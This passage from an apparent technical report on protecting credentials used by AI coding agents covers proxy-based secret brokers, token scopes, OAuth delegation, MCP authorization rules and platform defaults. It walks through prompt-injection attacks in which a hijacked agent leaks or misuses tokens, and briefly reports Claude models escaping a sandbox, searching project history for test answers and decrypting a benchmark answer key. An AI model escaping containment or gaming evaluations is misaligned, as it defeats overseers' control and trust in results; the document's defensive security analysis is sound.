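Suppose the agent opens the pull request with GitHub's command-line tool. Beforehand, the developer gives the broker the GitHub token and allows the token to be sent only to api.github.com and only in the Authorization header. The sandbox receives a placeholder, a string that stands in for the token but can't be used to authenticate. In Tracekit Box, the placeholder is `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits.

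1. The command-line tool reads the placeholder from the environment variable where it expects a token, and puts it in the Authorization header.
2. The request goes to the broker's proxy, which checks the host against the allowlist.
3. The proxy decrypts the request by TLS interception and checks that the placeholder is in the permitted header of a request to the permitted host.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
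5. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, verifies GitHub's certificate and forwards the request.
6. GitHub creates the pull request and replies. The proxy searches the reply for the token and masks any copy before passing the reply to the sandbox.

Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes much the same sequence, without the last step, for Hermes, an open-source agent. The pseudocode below simplifies the rules in Tracekit Box.

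```
handle(request):
    if request.host is not on the allowlist:             refuse
    if the TLS server name differs from request.host:    refuse

    for each secret s:
        if s.placeholder is anywhere except s.header:    refuse
        if s.placeholder is in s.header
           and request.host is not in s.hosts:           refuse
        if s.value is anywhere in the request:           refuse

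    for each secret s with its placeholder in s.header:
        replace s.placeholder with s.value

    connect to request.host
    if the host's certificate is not valid:              refuse
    reply = send(request)

    for each secret s:
        mask s.value wherever it appears in reply
    return reply
```

The real system differs in two ways. It holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes so that a person can approve it. By default, it decrypts HTTPS traffic only for hosts that have a secret, so a placeholder could reach another approved host unnoticed, though it would be useless to that host.

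The host rule is the most important, because without it an injected instruction could make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the broker would fill in the real token. The header rule matters at any host where users publish text. If the broker also replaced placeholders in request bodies, an agent that mentioned the placeholder in a public comment would end up publishing the real token.

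Some services expect a key in the request body, so brokers often support inserting it there. Docker's *Credentials* describes a type of secret that the proxy inserts wherever the placeholder appears in traffic to the chosen domain. Anthropic lets developers choose between the header and the body for secrets in its vaults. Replacing placeholders in the body seems safe only for hosts where strangers can't read what the agent writes.

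The rule against the real value catches a secret that has reached the sandbox some other way. Tracekit Box looks for the value in plain form and in four common encodings. It also tries to keep such copies out of the sandbox. When it copies a project in, it leaves out `.env` files, SSH keys and other common credential files, and it won't start if any remaining file contains one of the broker's secrets.

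That precaution is useful because a broker doesn't protect a second copy of a token. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* describes tests run inside Anthropic's sandbox in April 2026. The agent could read environment variables, mounted files and the standing instructions, so the vault didn't protect any key a developer pasted into them.

The pseudocode also has a gap, because it searches only for secrets that the broker holds. It would let an attacker-supplied credential through to an approved host. A stricter broker would reject that credential, as Cowork's repaired proxy does.

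A broker also needs to fail safely. By default, Hermes does not start a sandbox if the proxy is enabled but not running. If the developer turns that check off, the sandbox starts anyway, with direct internet access and the real keys.

### How the main designs differ

| System | What the sandbox holds | Where the real secret can go | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web's Git proxy | A limited credential for the proxy | GitHub | Checks the repository and branch |
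| Managed Agents vault | A placeholder, or nothing for MCP tools | Domains or MCP servers that the developer registers | New keys take effect during a session |
| OpenAI's `domain_secrets` | A placeholder name such as `$API_KEY` | The domain listed with the secret | Part of the network policy |
| Cloudflare's outbound Workers | Nothing | Wherever the developer's code sends it | Developers write the rules as a program |
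| Tracekit Box | A placeholder | Exact hosts, in one header | Masks replies and signs a record of each use |

Anthropic's vault began by storing logins for MCP servers. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a dedicated proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call. The harness never handles the credential either, so a secret can't leak into the conversation through it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced vault support for command-line tools, which work with placeholders in environment variables. If a developer changes a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one on their next call.

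Tracekit Box blocks a placeholder sent to an unapproved host when it can read the traffic. Anthropic's vault lets the request through with the literal placeholder in it, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. The secret is safe either way, but blocking also produces a record, which is useful because a placeholder sent to an unexpected host is good evidence that someone has hijacked the agent.

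A developer can mark a vault secret as "unrestricted". Anthropic then inserts it in requests to any host that the sandbox's network policy allows, so only that policy limits where the secret can be sent. hi120ki found that, as of April 2026, the default policy allowed nearly the whole internet. With both settings, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

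A hosted vault also needs rules about who may use each secret. hi120ki points out that Anthropic shares vault credentials across a workspace. An employee with API access could start a session with a colleague's vault, and the agent would act as that colleague in Notion or Slack. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, this time involving a coworker rather than a stranger. hi120ki proposes giving only administrators direct access to the vaults. Other employees would use a separate program, published by hi120ki, that lets them register their own credentials and picks the right vault for each session.

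OpenAI's `domain_secrets` feature is for OpenAI-hosted containers, where all outbound traffic passes through one proxy. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that this proxy enforces the allowlist and inserts secrets only for approved destinations. OpenAI's *Shell* adds that raw secrets do not persist on the API servers. A newer OpenAI service has vaults that work much like Anthropic's. OpenAI logs in to MCP servers itself, and a network proxy replaces placeholders in requests from the sandbox.

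In an example from Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), the developer's handler adds the token to every request to github.com, whatever its path or method, so the design doesn't need a placeholder. The handler can also look up a different key for each sandbox. This is very flexible, but developers who want to limit the path or method have to write that check themselves and are responsible for any mistakes in it.

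Some tools won't run without a local credential, so the sandbox may need a dummy one even if the broker ignores its contents. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes this setup for agents on Google's Gemini API. The sandbox sets the GitHub token to "dummy" so that the command-line tool will run, and Google's proxy replaces it with the real token in outgoing requests.

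Another research system, *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), narrows the conditions further. Its proxy inserts a secret only if the request's domain, its method and the start of its path all match. For the bug fix, the broker could add the GitHub token when the agent creates a pull request and withhold it when the agent tries to delete the repository.

Zhao tested the whole system with 80 attacks in eight categories. On both macOS and Linux, all 80 succeeded without Aegis OS and none succeeded with it. When Zhao switched off one component at a time, the attacks that component was meant to stop succeeded again. This is good evidence that each component does its job, but weaker evidence about attacks Zhao did not think of, since Zhao designed both the defences and the test.

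### Testing Tracekit Box

In evaluating Tracekit Box, Ghosh is unusually open about how a broker can go wrong. Tracekit Box runs each job in its own small virtual machine with no network card. Code inside can communicate with the outside only through a few channels that a program on the host controls, and the broker is part of that program.

All 13 scripted checks in the main test passed on real hardware on 26 October 2026. Two concerned secrets. In one, a test server received the real value in the Authorization header, while code in the virtual machine could read only the placeholder. In the other, a request with the same placeholder in a different header was refused. Other checks confirmed that the virtual machine had no network interface and that the proxy refused the cloud metadata address. Each check covered one typical case of a rule, so passing showed that the rule worked in that case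 but did not rule out gaps.

Ghosh looked for gaps by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Fifteen fuzzing programs produced nine findings, six of them in the proxy. Ghosh fixed them all.

The most serious flaw would have allowed credential theft. Code in the sandbox could send a request through an encrypted connection to the permitted host but write a different site's address inside the request. The proxy's parser read that form of address as having no host, so the host check passed. The proxy then added the real secret and forwarded the request. If the receiving server had forwarded the request to the address inside it, the other site could have received the secret, while the signed record named only the permitted host. The proxy now refuses such requests.

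Three other findings concerned the masking of secrets in replies. Replies with an invalid status code skipped masking. The text that replaced a secret could combine with the surrounding characters to form the secret again. When a reply arrived in pieces, parts of a secret could remain unmasked if that secret contained another one.

Any new broker might contain mistakes like these, and a simple test of normal requests would have missed all of them. Ghosh also says that nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape. The scripted checks and the fuzzing show that the broker resists known kinds of errors, but a determined agent might combine features in ways that neither test covers.

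Ghosh also ran a demonstration by hand with a real GitHub token. The system signed 102 records, including decisions on 39 connections. The records showed one use of the token, at api.github.com. A record of a secret's use lists the secret's name and the host, but never the secret's value. After an incident, a developer could use these records to find out when the agent used each credential.

### Where substitution fails

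Brokers work best when a program reads a secret and copies it unchanged into a web request, but several common situations don't fit this pattern.

Some programs check a key's format at startup and reject a placeholder that looks wrong. This is the easiest problem to solve, because Docker lets developers choose a placeholder with the expected length and prefix.

Software that rejects the proxy's certificate is a harder problem. Hermes sets environment variables so that common tools written in Python and Node.js, and the download tool curl, trust its certificate authority. But some programs "pin" certificates, meaning they accept only the ones their developers chose in advance, and such variables can't change that. Tracekit Box reduces the problem by decrypting HTTPS traffic only for hosts that have a secret. Its certificate authority is also valid only for those hosts, so it could not impersonate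 any other site. But on those connections the proxy supports only an older version of HTTP and refuses WebSockets, which some applications use for continuous two-way communication.

Substitution doesn't work for signed requests. Amazon's cloud services use a scheme called SigV4, in which the client uses its secret *k* and the contents of the request *m* to compute a signature *S*(*k*, *m*), then sends the signature but not the secret. Amazon does the same calculation and compares the results. If the sandbox holds a placeholder *p*, the client sends *S*(*p*, *m*), which doesn't match, and Amazon rejects the request. The broker can't fix this by replacing *p* with *k*, because *p* doesn't appear in the request.

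Google's service accounts cause a similar problem, because the client uses a key file to get temporary tokens. Nous Research says that its proxy covers neither scheme. If a developer needs those services, the real keys stay in the sandbox, and the setup program only gives a warning.

The general remedy is to move signing outside the sandbox as well. The broker would hold the key, receive an unsigned request and compute the signature. Docker's forwarded SSH agent already works this way. However, the broker would need separate code for every signing scheme.

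Protocols other than HTTP need their own solutions too. Tracekit Box carries no SSH traffic, and Managed Agents rejects SSH addresses for repositories, so developers have to use Git over HTTPS. Databases are a more serious gap, because their logins usually travel in the databases' own protocols. A developer could put a small service in front of the database to hold the login and accept requests over HTTP. Unlike a general broker, the service could also refuse dangerous commands.

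The last problem is a host that repeats what it receives. OpenAI's sample code for `domain_secrets` sends a secret to httpbin.org, a testing site that returns each request's headers, and asks the model to report the result. According to OpenAI's documentation, raw secrets do not appear in the model's context. In this example, that can be true only if the proxy also masks the secret in the reply, and the documentation doesn't mention any masking.

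Masking can miss credentials. Tracekit Box searches for a secret in five forms, so it would miss one that a host returned in any other form. A broker also can't mask a secret it has never held. Some services let the holder of one key create another, and the reply then delivers the new key into the sandbox. The safest course is to bind secrets only to hosts that neither repeat them nor issue new ones, or to block requests that would make a host do either.

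### Copying a secret and using it

A broker that works properly stops anyone from copying the secret out of the sandbox, but the agent can still use the secret. If an injected instruction tells the agent to delete a repository through GitHub's API, the request has the right placeholder in the right header and goes to the right host. So the broker adds the token, and GitHub deletes the repository if the token allows it. Pluto Security, which considers the vault the strongest part of Anthropic's design, likewise describes the remaining danger as misuse of permissions the agent already has.

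The agent can still use the developer's credential at GitHub, but the attacker can't use it from their own machine. This shortens the period of danger, because the attacker loses access when the sandbox stops. Tracekit Box closes all outbound connections as soon as a shutdown begins, so the agent can't make a last request during shutdown.

In the Cline incident, the stolen token still worked after Cline had shut down the vulnerable job. If a broker had held that token, the intruder would have had to publish from inside Cline's own job, and shutting down the vulnerable job would probably have ended the attack. The intruder could still have published a release before the shutdown.

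Brokering would have helped PocketOS less. If Crane had given the agent brokered access to Railway with the same powerful token, the deletion would still have gone through. The benefit would have come earlier, because Crane would have had to choose which secrets to give the broker, and so to consider whether the agent needed that token at all.

Anyone who can reach the broker and present a valid placeholder may be able to use the secret behind it. On Linux, other containers on the same machine can normally reach Hermes's proxy, though machines elsewhere on the network cannot. A broker can prevent this misuse by accepting each placeholder only from the sandbox that received it. Anthropic does this for the token that each container uses to log in to its outbound proxy. When Pluto Security tried to use one container's token from another, the proxy rejected it.

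### Putting every secret in one place

The obvious objection to brokers is that they concentrate risk by gathering all the secrets into a single new program, which has to process requests from code that may be hostile. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. The established software that isolates its sandboxes has been dependable, but its custom proxy failed in the Cowork leak, and Anthropic writes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Ghosh's results also support it, since most of the bugs were in the proxy and the worst of them could have leaked a real secret.

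Without a broker, secrets usually stay in the sandbox, where an attacker needs only a persuasive prompt to get them, like the one in Anthropic's February exercise. To get a secret from a broker, an attacker has to find a flaw in its code, which developers can test, repair and keep small.

The Cowork leak is also weaker evidence against brokers than it first appears, because the proxy that failed was a host-name filter and held none of the user's credentials. Anthropic, which issued the warning, fixed the leak with another custom proxy, so it evidently thinks a well-designed proxy is worth the risks. However, each new proxy is also another component that Anthropic has built itself.

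Moving secrets from sandboxes to a single broker can reduce the average loss but make the worst case much worse. Suppose that 100 sandboxes hold one secret each and that each has a 5% chance of leaking it. The expected loss is five secrets. If a single broker instead holds all 100 secrets and has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every one, the expected loss falls to one secret, but there is now a 1% chance of losing all 100 at once. The broker reduces the average loss whenever its chance of failure is lower than a sandbox's, however many secrets there are. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

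Good design can reduce the worst-case damage. Tracekit Box gives each sandbox its own proxy, and Hermes passes its proxy only the keys that the developer has mapped to placeholders. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the authority's private key inside the program that handles that sandbox's traffic. Hermes instead uses one authority for every sandbox, with a certificate that lasts ten years. Nous Research warns that the protection fails if someone steals that authority's private key.

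The objection is strongest against a large shared vault of long-lived secrets, because one flaw could affect many unrelated customers. It is weak against a small broker that holds two or three secrets for a single task. For the bug fix, a broker would need only the GitHub token and the model API key. If it failed completely, it would expose the same two secrets that an ordinary sandbox would have held.

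## Limiting what a credential allows

A broker adds the developer's token to harmful and useful requests alike, so the damage depends on what GitHub permits the holder of that token to do. These permissions are the set *P* in the three conditions for an action. The developer can shrink *P* by choosing a more limited credential.

### Four limits

A credential can have four kinds of limit. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, such as reading one repository. Its lifetime is how long it works. A recipient limit, which standards call an "audience", names the services that should accept it. A sender limit ties the credential to a private key, so a service accepts it only from someone who can prove they hold that key.

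A token can have a scope, an expiry time, permitted recipients and a key. Given such a token, a service should perform a requested operation only if the scope covers that operation on that resource, the token has not expired, the service is a permitted recipient, and the sender proves possession of the key. Ordinary bearer tokens have no key, and many have no expiry time either.

The limits differ in how well they work against misuse by the agent and against theft.

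| Limit | Agent misuses the credential | Thief uses a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Blocks anything outside the scope | Blocks anything outside the scope |
| Lifetime | Blocks only requests after expiry | Ends the thief's access at expiry |
| Recipient | Blocks requests to other services | Blocks requests to other services |
| Sender | No effect if the agent can get requests signed | Makes the copy useless without the key |

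Of the limits on a credential, scope gives the most protection against a manipulated agent. The agent can send a harmful request within seconds, long before even a short-lived token expires, and the request goes to the right service from the right sender. Lifetime and sender limits mainly reduce the damage from a stolen credential.

### Three tokens for one database

To find out why the export drops the last row, the agent may need to compare an exported file with the `reports` table in the company's database. Suppose the database has 40 tables, including ones for customer records and payments, and a small web service in front of it checks a token on every request. Suppose also that an injected instruction then takes over the agent.

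| Token | Worst misuse by the agent | Worst result if a thief copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, no expiry | Copies or deletes all 40 tables | The same, plus new administrator accounts that survive the token's revocation |
| Read-only, no expiry | Copies all 40 tables | The thief keeps copying new records until the company revokes the token |
| Read-only, `reports` table, ten minutes | Copies the `reports` table | The thief copies the `reports` table before the token expires |

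The read-only token removes the risk of deletion. Anthropic writes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. But the agent can still read the customer records, and restoring a backup can't undo a leak. To leak the records, the agent would need a way to send them out, so the network limits matter most for this token.

The third token's scope protects the other 39 tables, but its ten-minute lifetime does little to protect the `reports` table. If the service returns 1,000 rows per request and the agent sends ten requests a second, the agent can copy six million rows before the token expires. To protect that table, the company could limit the token to the few rows the bug affects or give the agent a copy of the table filled with invented data.

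A short token lifetime doesn't limit how long a hijacked agent has access if the sandbox can get a new token on request, because the agent can keep renewing it for the whole session. The service that issues tokens should stop renewing them when the task ends or after a fixed number of renewals.

### One delegation, step by step

The company could create the ten-minute token with OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and other services accept them.

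Three extensions to OAuth supply the limits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) describes how a program can trade one token for another with fewer permissions. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707) defines a field in which a program names the service where it will use a token. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449) adds the sender limit, which restricts a token's use to the program that holds the matching private key.

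With a broker outside the sandbox, the developer's permission could reach the agent like this:

1. The developer signs in, and the authorization server issues a token that identifies the developer. A field called `may_act` names the bug-fix agent as a party that may act for the developer.
2. The broker asks the authorization server to exchange this token for a narrower one. It sends the developer's token as the "subject token" and a token that identifies the agent as the "actor token". It requests permission to read the `reports` table and names the reports service as the recipient.
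3. The broker also creates a pair of keys and attaches a DPoP proof to its request. The proof contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens, the proof and the company's policy. It confirms that `may_act` names this agent, then issues a new token tied to the broker's public key.
5. When the agent queries the table, the broker adds the new token and a fresh proof to the request. The proof's signature covers the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
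6. The reports service checks the proof and each of the token's limits, then runs the query.

The new token would contain roughly these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The developer | Whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | The bug-fix agent | Who is using it |
| `aud` | The reports service | Recipient limit |
| `scope` | Read the `reports` table | Scope |
| `exp` | Ten minutes after issue | Lifetime |
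| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the broker's public key | Sender limit |

The `act` field makes the exchange a delegation. Without it, the exchange would be what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, and the service couldn't distinguish the agent from the developer. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, the new token can list both, one nested inside the other. The service bases its decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed only as a record.

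The exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so the agent's token may keep working after the developer's original token stops, unless the company has built a way to cancel both. This is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short, and the token in the standard's example lasts 60 seconds. The authorization server should also check which program is asking for the exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

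A token that grants several permissions on several services can allow more than its owner intended. Suppose the agent also has to comment on the bug in the company's ticket system. It needs to read reports and write tickets, but a single token with `read` and `write` permissions for both services would also let it write to the reports database and read tickets. Using two tokens, one that can only read reports and one that can only write tickets, avoids this.

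Separate tokens also help if a service is malicious or compromised. A service that receives a bearer token could present it to any other service that accepts it, so Campbell and colleagues encourage naming one recipient per token. They also advise including the customer's part of the web address in the recipient's name when many customers share a service, so that a token for one customer's area fails in another's.

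The DPoP standard, by Fett and colleagues, describes recipient limits as "prohibitively cumbersome" in many systems and sender limits as more robust. Two of the three people who wrote the resource-indicator standard also worked on DPoP, so this is a fairly credible concession. But for an agent, a sender limit does not replace a recipient limit, because it does not stop the broker itself from sending a valid request to the wrong service.

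DPoP's protection also depends on where the private key is kept. A malicious script in a web page can use the page's key to sign requests even if it can't copy the key. Fett and colleagues put this threat outside DPoP's scope because they see no practical defence once the script is running. An agent's sandbox has the same problem, since any code that can use the key can sign requests. That code could also sign proofs dated in the future and send them out with the token. To guard against this, a service can require each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

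Keeping the key in the broker prevents code in the sandbox from making its own proofs, but the broker will still sign any request that its rules allow.

### Why an MCP server may not pass a token on

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server often has to call another service to answer a request. Suppose the company's reports service is an MCP server that gets its data from a separate data warehouse. In the simplest design, the agent's MCP client would send the server a warehouse token, and the server would forward it unchanged to the warehouse.

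Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an MCP server to check that each token was issued specifically for it, and the server "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". The client must also name the server in the `resource` field when it requests a token. These rules belong to the protocol version of 28 July 2026, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes as the protocol's fifth release, with stricter authorization.

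Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons why an MCP server should not accept tokens meant for other services. A client with a token for a data warehouse could skip the server and call the warehouse directly, bypassing any request checks or rate limits in the server. The warehouse's logs could show the wrong program as the source of a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen token could also use the server as a relay for taking data.

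The MCP server should instead get its own token for the warehouse, which the Model Context Protocol's security requirements describe as a separate token issued by the warehouse's authorization server. If the warehouse and the MCP server accept tokens from the same authorization server, token exchange is a natural way to get one. The MCP server trades the token it received for one that works only at the warehouse and can still identify the developer.

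The rule does not cover every MCP server, because authorization is optional in MCP. A server can comply with the protocol and still accept requests with no token. The authorization rules also apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. According to the specification, a server that runs on the developer's own machine and exchanges text directly with the agent's program should instead take its credentials from the environment. Coding agents often use such local servers, which brings back the risks of credentials in environment variables.

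A server can follow the rule and still be a confused deputy. If it checks the developer's token but then queries the warehouse with its own administrator token, the agent can get data that the developer isn't allowed to see. The server has to apply the developer's limits to its own requests.

The best-practices document describes another version of the problem, involving consent. Some MCP servers use a single identity with an outside service for all their clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip its approval page the next time, even if the request comes from an attacker's client that the user never approved. MCP therefore requires such servers to get the user's consent for each client before contacting the outside service.

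### Starting small and asking for more

Nobody can predict every permission a long task will need, so MCP lets a client start with a small scope and add to it. If a token lacks a permission, the server should refuse the request and list the permissions the operation requires. The client can then ask the authorization server for a token with those permissions and try again. The best-practices document warns against starting with broad scopes such as `db:*` or `admin:*`, which cover every database or administrative operation.

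Letting a client request more permissions after a refusal is vulnerable to prompt injection. An injected instruction can make the agent attempt a privileged operation, and when the operation is refused, the client requests the permission the attacker needs. Asking the user to approve the request is a weaker defence when users see so many prompts that they may approve without checking. A company can avoid this by setting a maximum scope for each task that approvals during the task cannot raise.

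Scopes also tend to grow, because the client combines new permissions with those it has already requested to avoid losing the earlier ones. After a long session, the token may permit everything the agent needed at any point. If the server doesn't specify a scope at the start, the client asks for every permission the server lists, or leaves the scope out of its request if there is no list. Model Context Protocol defends this default on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't judge which permissions matter, so the authorization server and the user should decide. That is reasonable for a client that connects to thousands of unfamiliar services, but it makes it very important that the server's list is short and accurate.

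### Agents that cannot write

For some tasks, the agent doesn't need a credential that can change anything. It prepares its work in an isolated place, and a separate step, which has its own credential, reviews the work and applies it.

Terok does this with what Vyskočil and colleagues call a git gateway. Before the container starts, Terok copies the project from GitHub or a similar site into a new repository on the developer's machine, with a separate copy for each task. Inside the container, the agent uses this copy instead of the real repository. It can create branches, commit and push freely, but its changes stay in the copy until the developer reviews them and forwards the good ones. The agent also can't read branches that Terok left out of the copy.

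With this design, an injected instruction to delete the repository destroys only the copy. The developer approves or rejects the finished work once instead of approving each command, which should reduce approval fatigue. Terok's gateway doesn't yet handle pull requests or bug reports, so the developer would open the pull request for the bug fix.

The main drawback is the need to review the agent's code, which Vyskočil and colleagues admit is difficult, especially if the agent is trying to hide something. They cite research by Siddiq and colleagues on more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests, which found that thorough review takes people more effort as agents write more code. A hurried reviewer could approve a hidden flaw, and the separate step would then publish it with full authority.

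A program can handle part of the review. For the bug fix, it could accept only changes to the export function and its tests, and reject any change to the files that control automated jobs, because those jobs may hold stronger credentials, as Cline's nightly job did. The program should apply fixed rules and treat the agent's output only as data. If another language model made the decision, text in the proposed change could manipulate that model too.

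The same method works for databases. The agent can write a script that changes a table and test it on a copy, then someone else can run it on the live database. The method works less well for tasks that require many quick changes to a live system, such as responding to an outage, because each change would have to wait for approval.

### The dispute over narrow scopes

Security specialists usually recommend giving a program only the permissions it needs, because other defences sometimes fail. If an injection gets past the model and the broker adds the token as designed, the token's scope is the last limit on the damage. Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes whenever one party acts with another's rights, because delegated rights can be abused.

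Anthropic warns that a narrow scope rests on a guess about what Claude can't do with it, and the company's experience gives this warning some support. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Claude didn't get around a narrow token in any of these examples, but they show models finding routes that the people who set the limits had not considered.

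The warning applies to some scopes more than others. If a token can only read the `reports` table, the worst result is easy to predict, because at most someone learns everything in the table. A more capable model can't get more than that from the token unless the service has a bug, although it might make better use of what it reads. The worst result is harder to predict for a token that can change the files controlling automated jobs. It depends on what those jobs can do and how cleverly someone uses them, and a developer could easily underestimate both.

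People also misjudge a credential's scope on their own, as PocketOS's founder did. A developer should therefore check what the host actually permits, ideally by trying an operation that should be forbidden on a test system.

The two sides are closer in practice than the warning suggests. Anthropic objects to relying on a narrow scope to make a token safe inside the sandbox, but it still gives each Cowork virtual machine a token with reduced permissions and recommends limiting what tools can do. The best argument for combining a broker with a narrow scope is that they fail for different reasons.

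If a token's scope is too narrow, the task stops until someone issues another token. Model Context Protocol lists bundling unrelated permissions to avoid future prompts as a common mistake, and developers under time pressure have an obvious reason to make it. They are therefore likely to keep using a narrow scope for longer if they can request it quickly than a slightly narrower one that takes a day to arrange.

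### Whose identity an agent should use

An agent can use its user's identity, its own, or a combination of the two. Let *U* be the set of operations the user may perform and *G* the set the agent may perform.

If the agent acts under the user's identity, it can do everything in *U*. This is easy to set up, and the agent never exceeds the user's authority. But most tasks need far less than *U*, and no one can tell from the service's logs whether the person or the agent made a request. Amazon's Kiro used its user's access this way.

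If the agent has its own identity, it can do everything in *G*. The company can then monitor the agent and revoke its access without locking out the user. But *G* may include operations the user isn't allowed to perform. For example, if a company-wide agent can read salary records, an employee without that access could ask the agent for them.

With a combined identity, a service can require both permissions, which limits the agent to *U* ∩ *G*. The delegated token for the `reports` table supports this because it names both the developer and the agent. The token exchange standard doesn't require services to use the intersection, so each company must add that rule to its own policy.

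Anthropic leaves the choice open but suggests the answer may be "a blend of the two". Cowork already combines them to some extent, since its session token works for the user's account but Anthropic can revoke it separately.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each running agent its own identity. Each agent serves one user and one task. The platform issues a new certificate when the agent starts and deletes the identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. The certificate identifies the agent when it opens an encrypted connection, before the service's own code runs. The agent can contact only services that a policy explicitly permits. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes Agyn, and their paper reports no attack tests. They say that some of the platform's finer access rules are unfinished.

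The US standards agency NIST has a project on the identity and authorization of AI agents. Six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including its American and British counterparts, have issued joint guidance on adopting agentic AI. Anthropic refers companies to both for the parts of agent security that containment doesn't cover, such as governance and monitoring.

Services also lack a common format for a combined identity. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards have useful parts, including the `act` field, but no consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a person across different kinds of token. The profile is one author's proposal from April 2026, not an adopted standard. A company that wants its logs to show both the developer and the agent therefore has to check that every service in the chain reads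 and records the `act` field.

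## How agent platforms set the two controls

Most of the protections described so far are optional, so an agent's actual limits depend heavily on its platform's default settings. The table compares ten products and gives the date when each maker's documentation described these settings. The default network reach listed for Managed Agents comes from hi120ki's April 2026 findings.

| Product | Documentation | Default reach | Who can widen it | Where third-party credentials live | Tied to a host? | Readable inside |
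|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a user's machine | Anthropic, October 2026 | Sandbox off. Once on, no hosts until someone approves them | The user, unless an administrator locks the list | On the machine, with optional placeholders | Only if the user lists hosts | Most of the machine's files |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic, November 2026 | A long preset list | The environment's creator, or an organisation's owner if shared | Proxies outside the virtual machine | Yes | Environment variables, repository |
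| Claude Cowork | Anthropic, May 2026 | An allowlist that includes Anthropic's API | Users add connectors; administrators approve local tool servers | The computer's keychain | The proxy accepts only the machine's own token at Anthropic's API | Folders the user chose, session token |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic, undated | Nearly the whole internet | The developer | Vault | Yes, unless "unrestricted" | Placeholders, mounted files |
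| Codex cloud | OpenAI, undated | None for the agent; full during setup | The user who configures the environment | Given to setup scripts, then removed | No host limit described | Environment variables, files left by setup |
| OpenAI's Agents API | OpenAI, September 2026 | Open | The developer, within any template | Vault | Yes, by exact name | Placeholders, environment variables |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, undated | GitHub's own hosts and a preset list | Repository administrators, unless the organisation stops them | GitHub's secret store, which withholds ordinary Actions secrets from the agent | No host limit described | Repository |
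| Cloudflare sandboxes | Cloudflare, April 2026 | No default-deny rule until the developer sets a list | The developer, even during a run | Developer's code outside the sandbox | Yes, if the code is specific to a host | Whatever the developer puts there |
| Vercel sandboxes | Vercel, undated | Set by the developer; an empty policy blocks everything | The developer, even during a run | Firewall outside the virtual machine | Yes, by domain | Whatever the developer puts there |
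| NVIDIA OpenShell | NVIDIA, undated | Only what the policy allows | Whoever controls the policy, even during a run | A central gateway, which passes them to a supervisor program | Through policy rules | Only file paths the policy names |

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, which leaves permission prompts or the auto mode classifier as the main safeguard. If the sandbox can't start because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. An administrator can make the program exit instead.

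When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. If the user has a rule that always allows `curl`, a common download tool, that rule also approves the retry, which then runs without a prompt or a network filter. Users can turn these retries off.

OpenShell's policy can depend on both the destination of a connection and the program that opens it. For the bug fix, a developer could let the package installer contact the registry but block other programs from doing so.

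### Offline in Codex cloud, open in the Agents API

OpenAI's two services have opposite defaults for network access. Codex cloud blocks internet access while the agent is working, and OpenAI cites "elevated security and safety risks" as the reason. In the Agents API, which is for developers building their own agents, hosted sandboxes can contact any host unless the developer restricts them.

Codex cloud can work offline because the platform handles the steps that need a network. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the service copies the repository into a container, and then a setup script installs packages. When the agent finishes, the user sees the changes and can open a pull request. The agent could repair the export function and run the tests without contacting GitHub or the registry. But if the setup script missed a package, the agent couldn't fetch it.

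Some credentials remain readable under the offline default. Codex removes values that the developer marked as secrets, but ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task. Codex also saves the container's state after setup for up to 12 hours, and for business customers, everyone who can use that environment shares the saved copy. If a setup script wrote a password to a file, a colleague's agent could probably read it. OpenAI discards the saved copy when someone changes a secret, which limits how long an old password survives there.

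OpenAI gives no reason for the open default in the Agents API. A likely explanation is that Codex does one kind of work, whereas developers use the API to build all sorts of agents, many of which need the web. But OpenAI's security advice for the API is to allow outbound traffic only to approved endpoints, and the default leaves it unrestricted unless the developer changes the network setting. With that default, a hijacked agent could upload every file in the sandbox to an attacker's server, even if the developer uses a vault.

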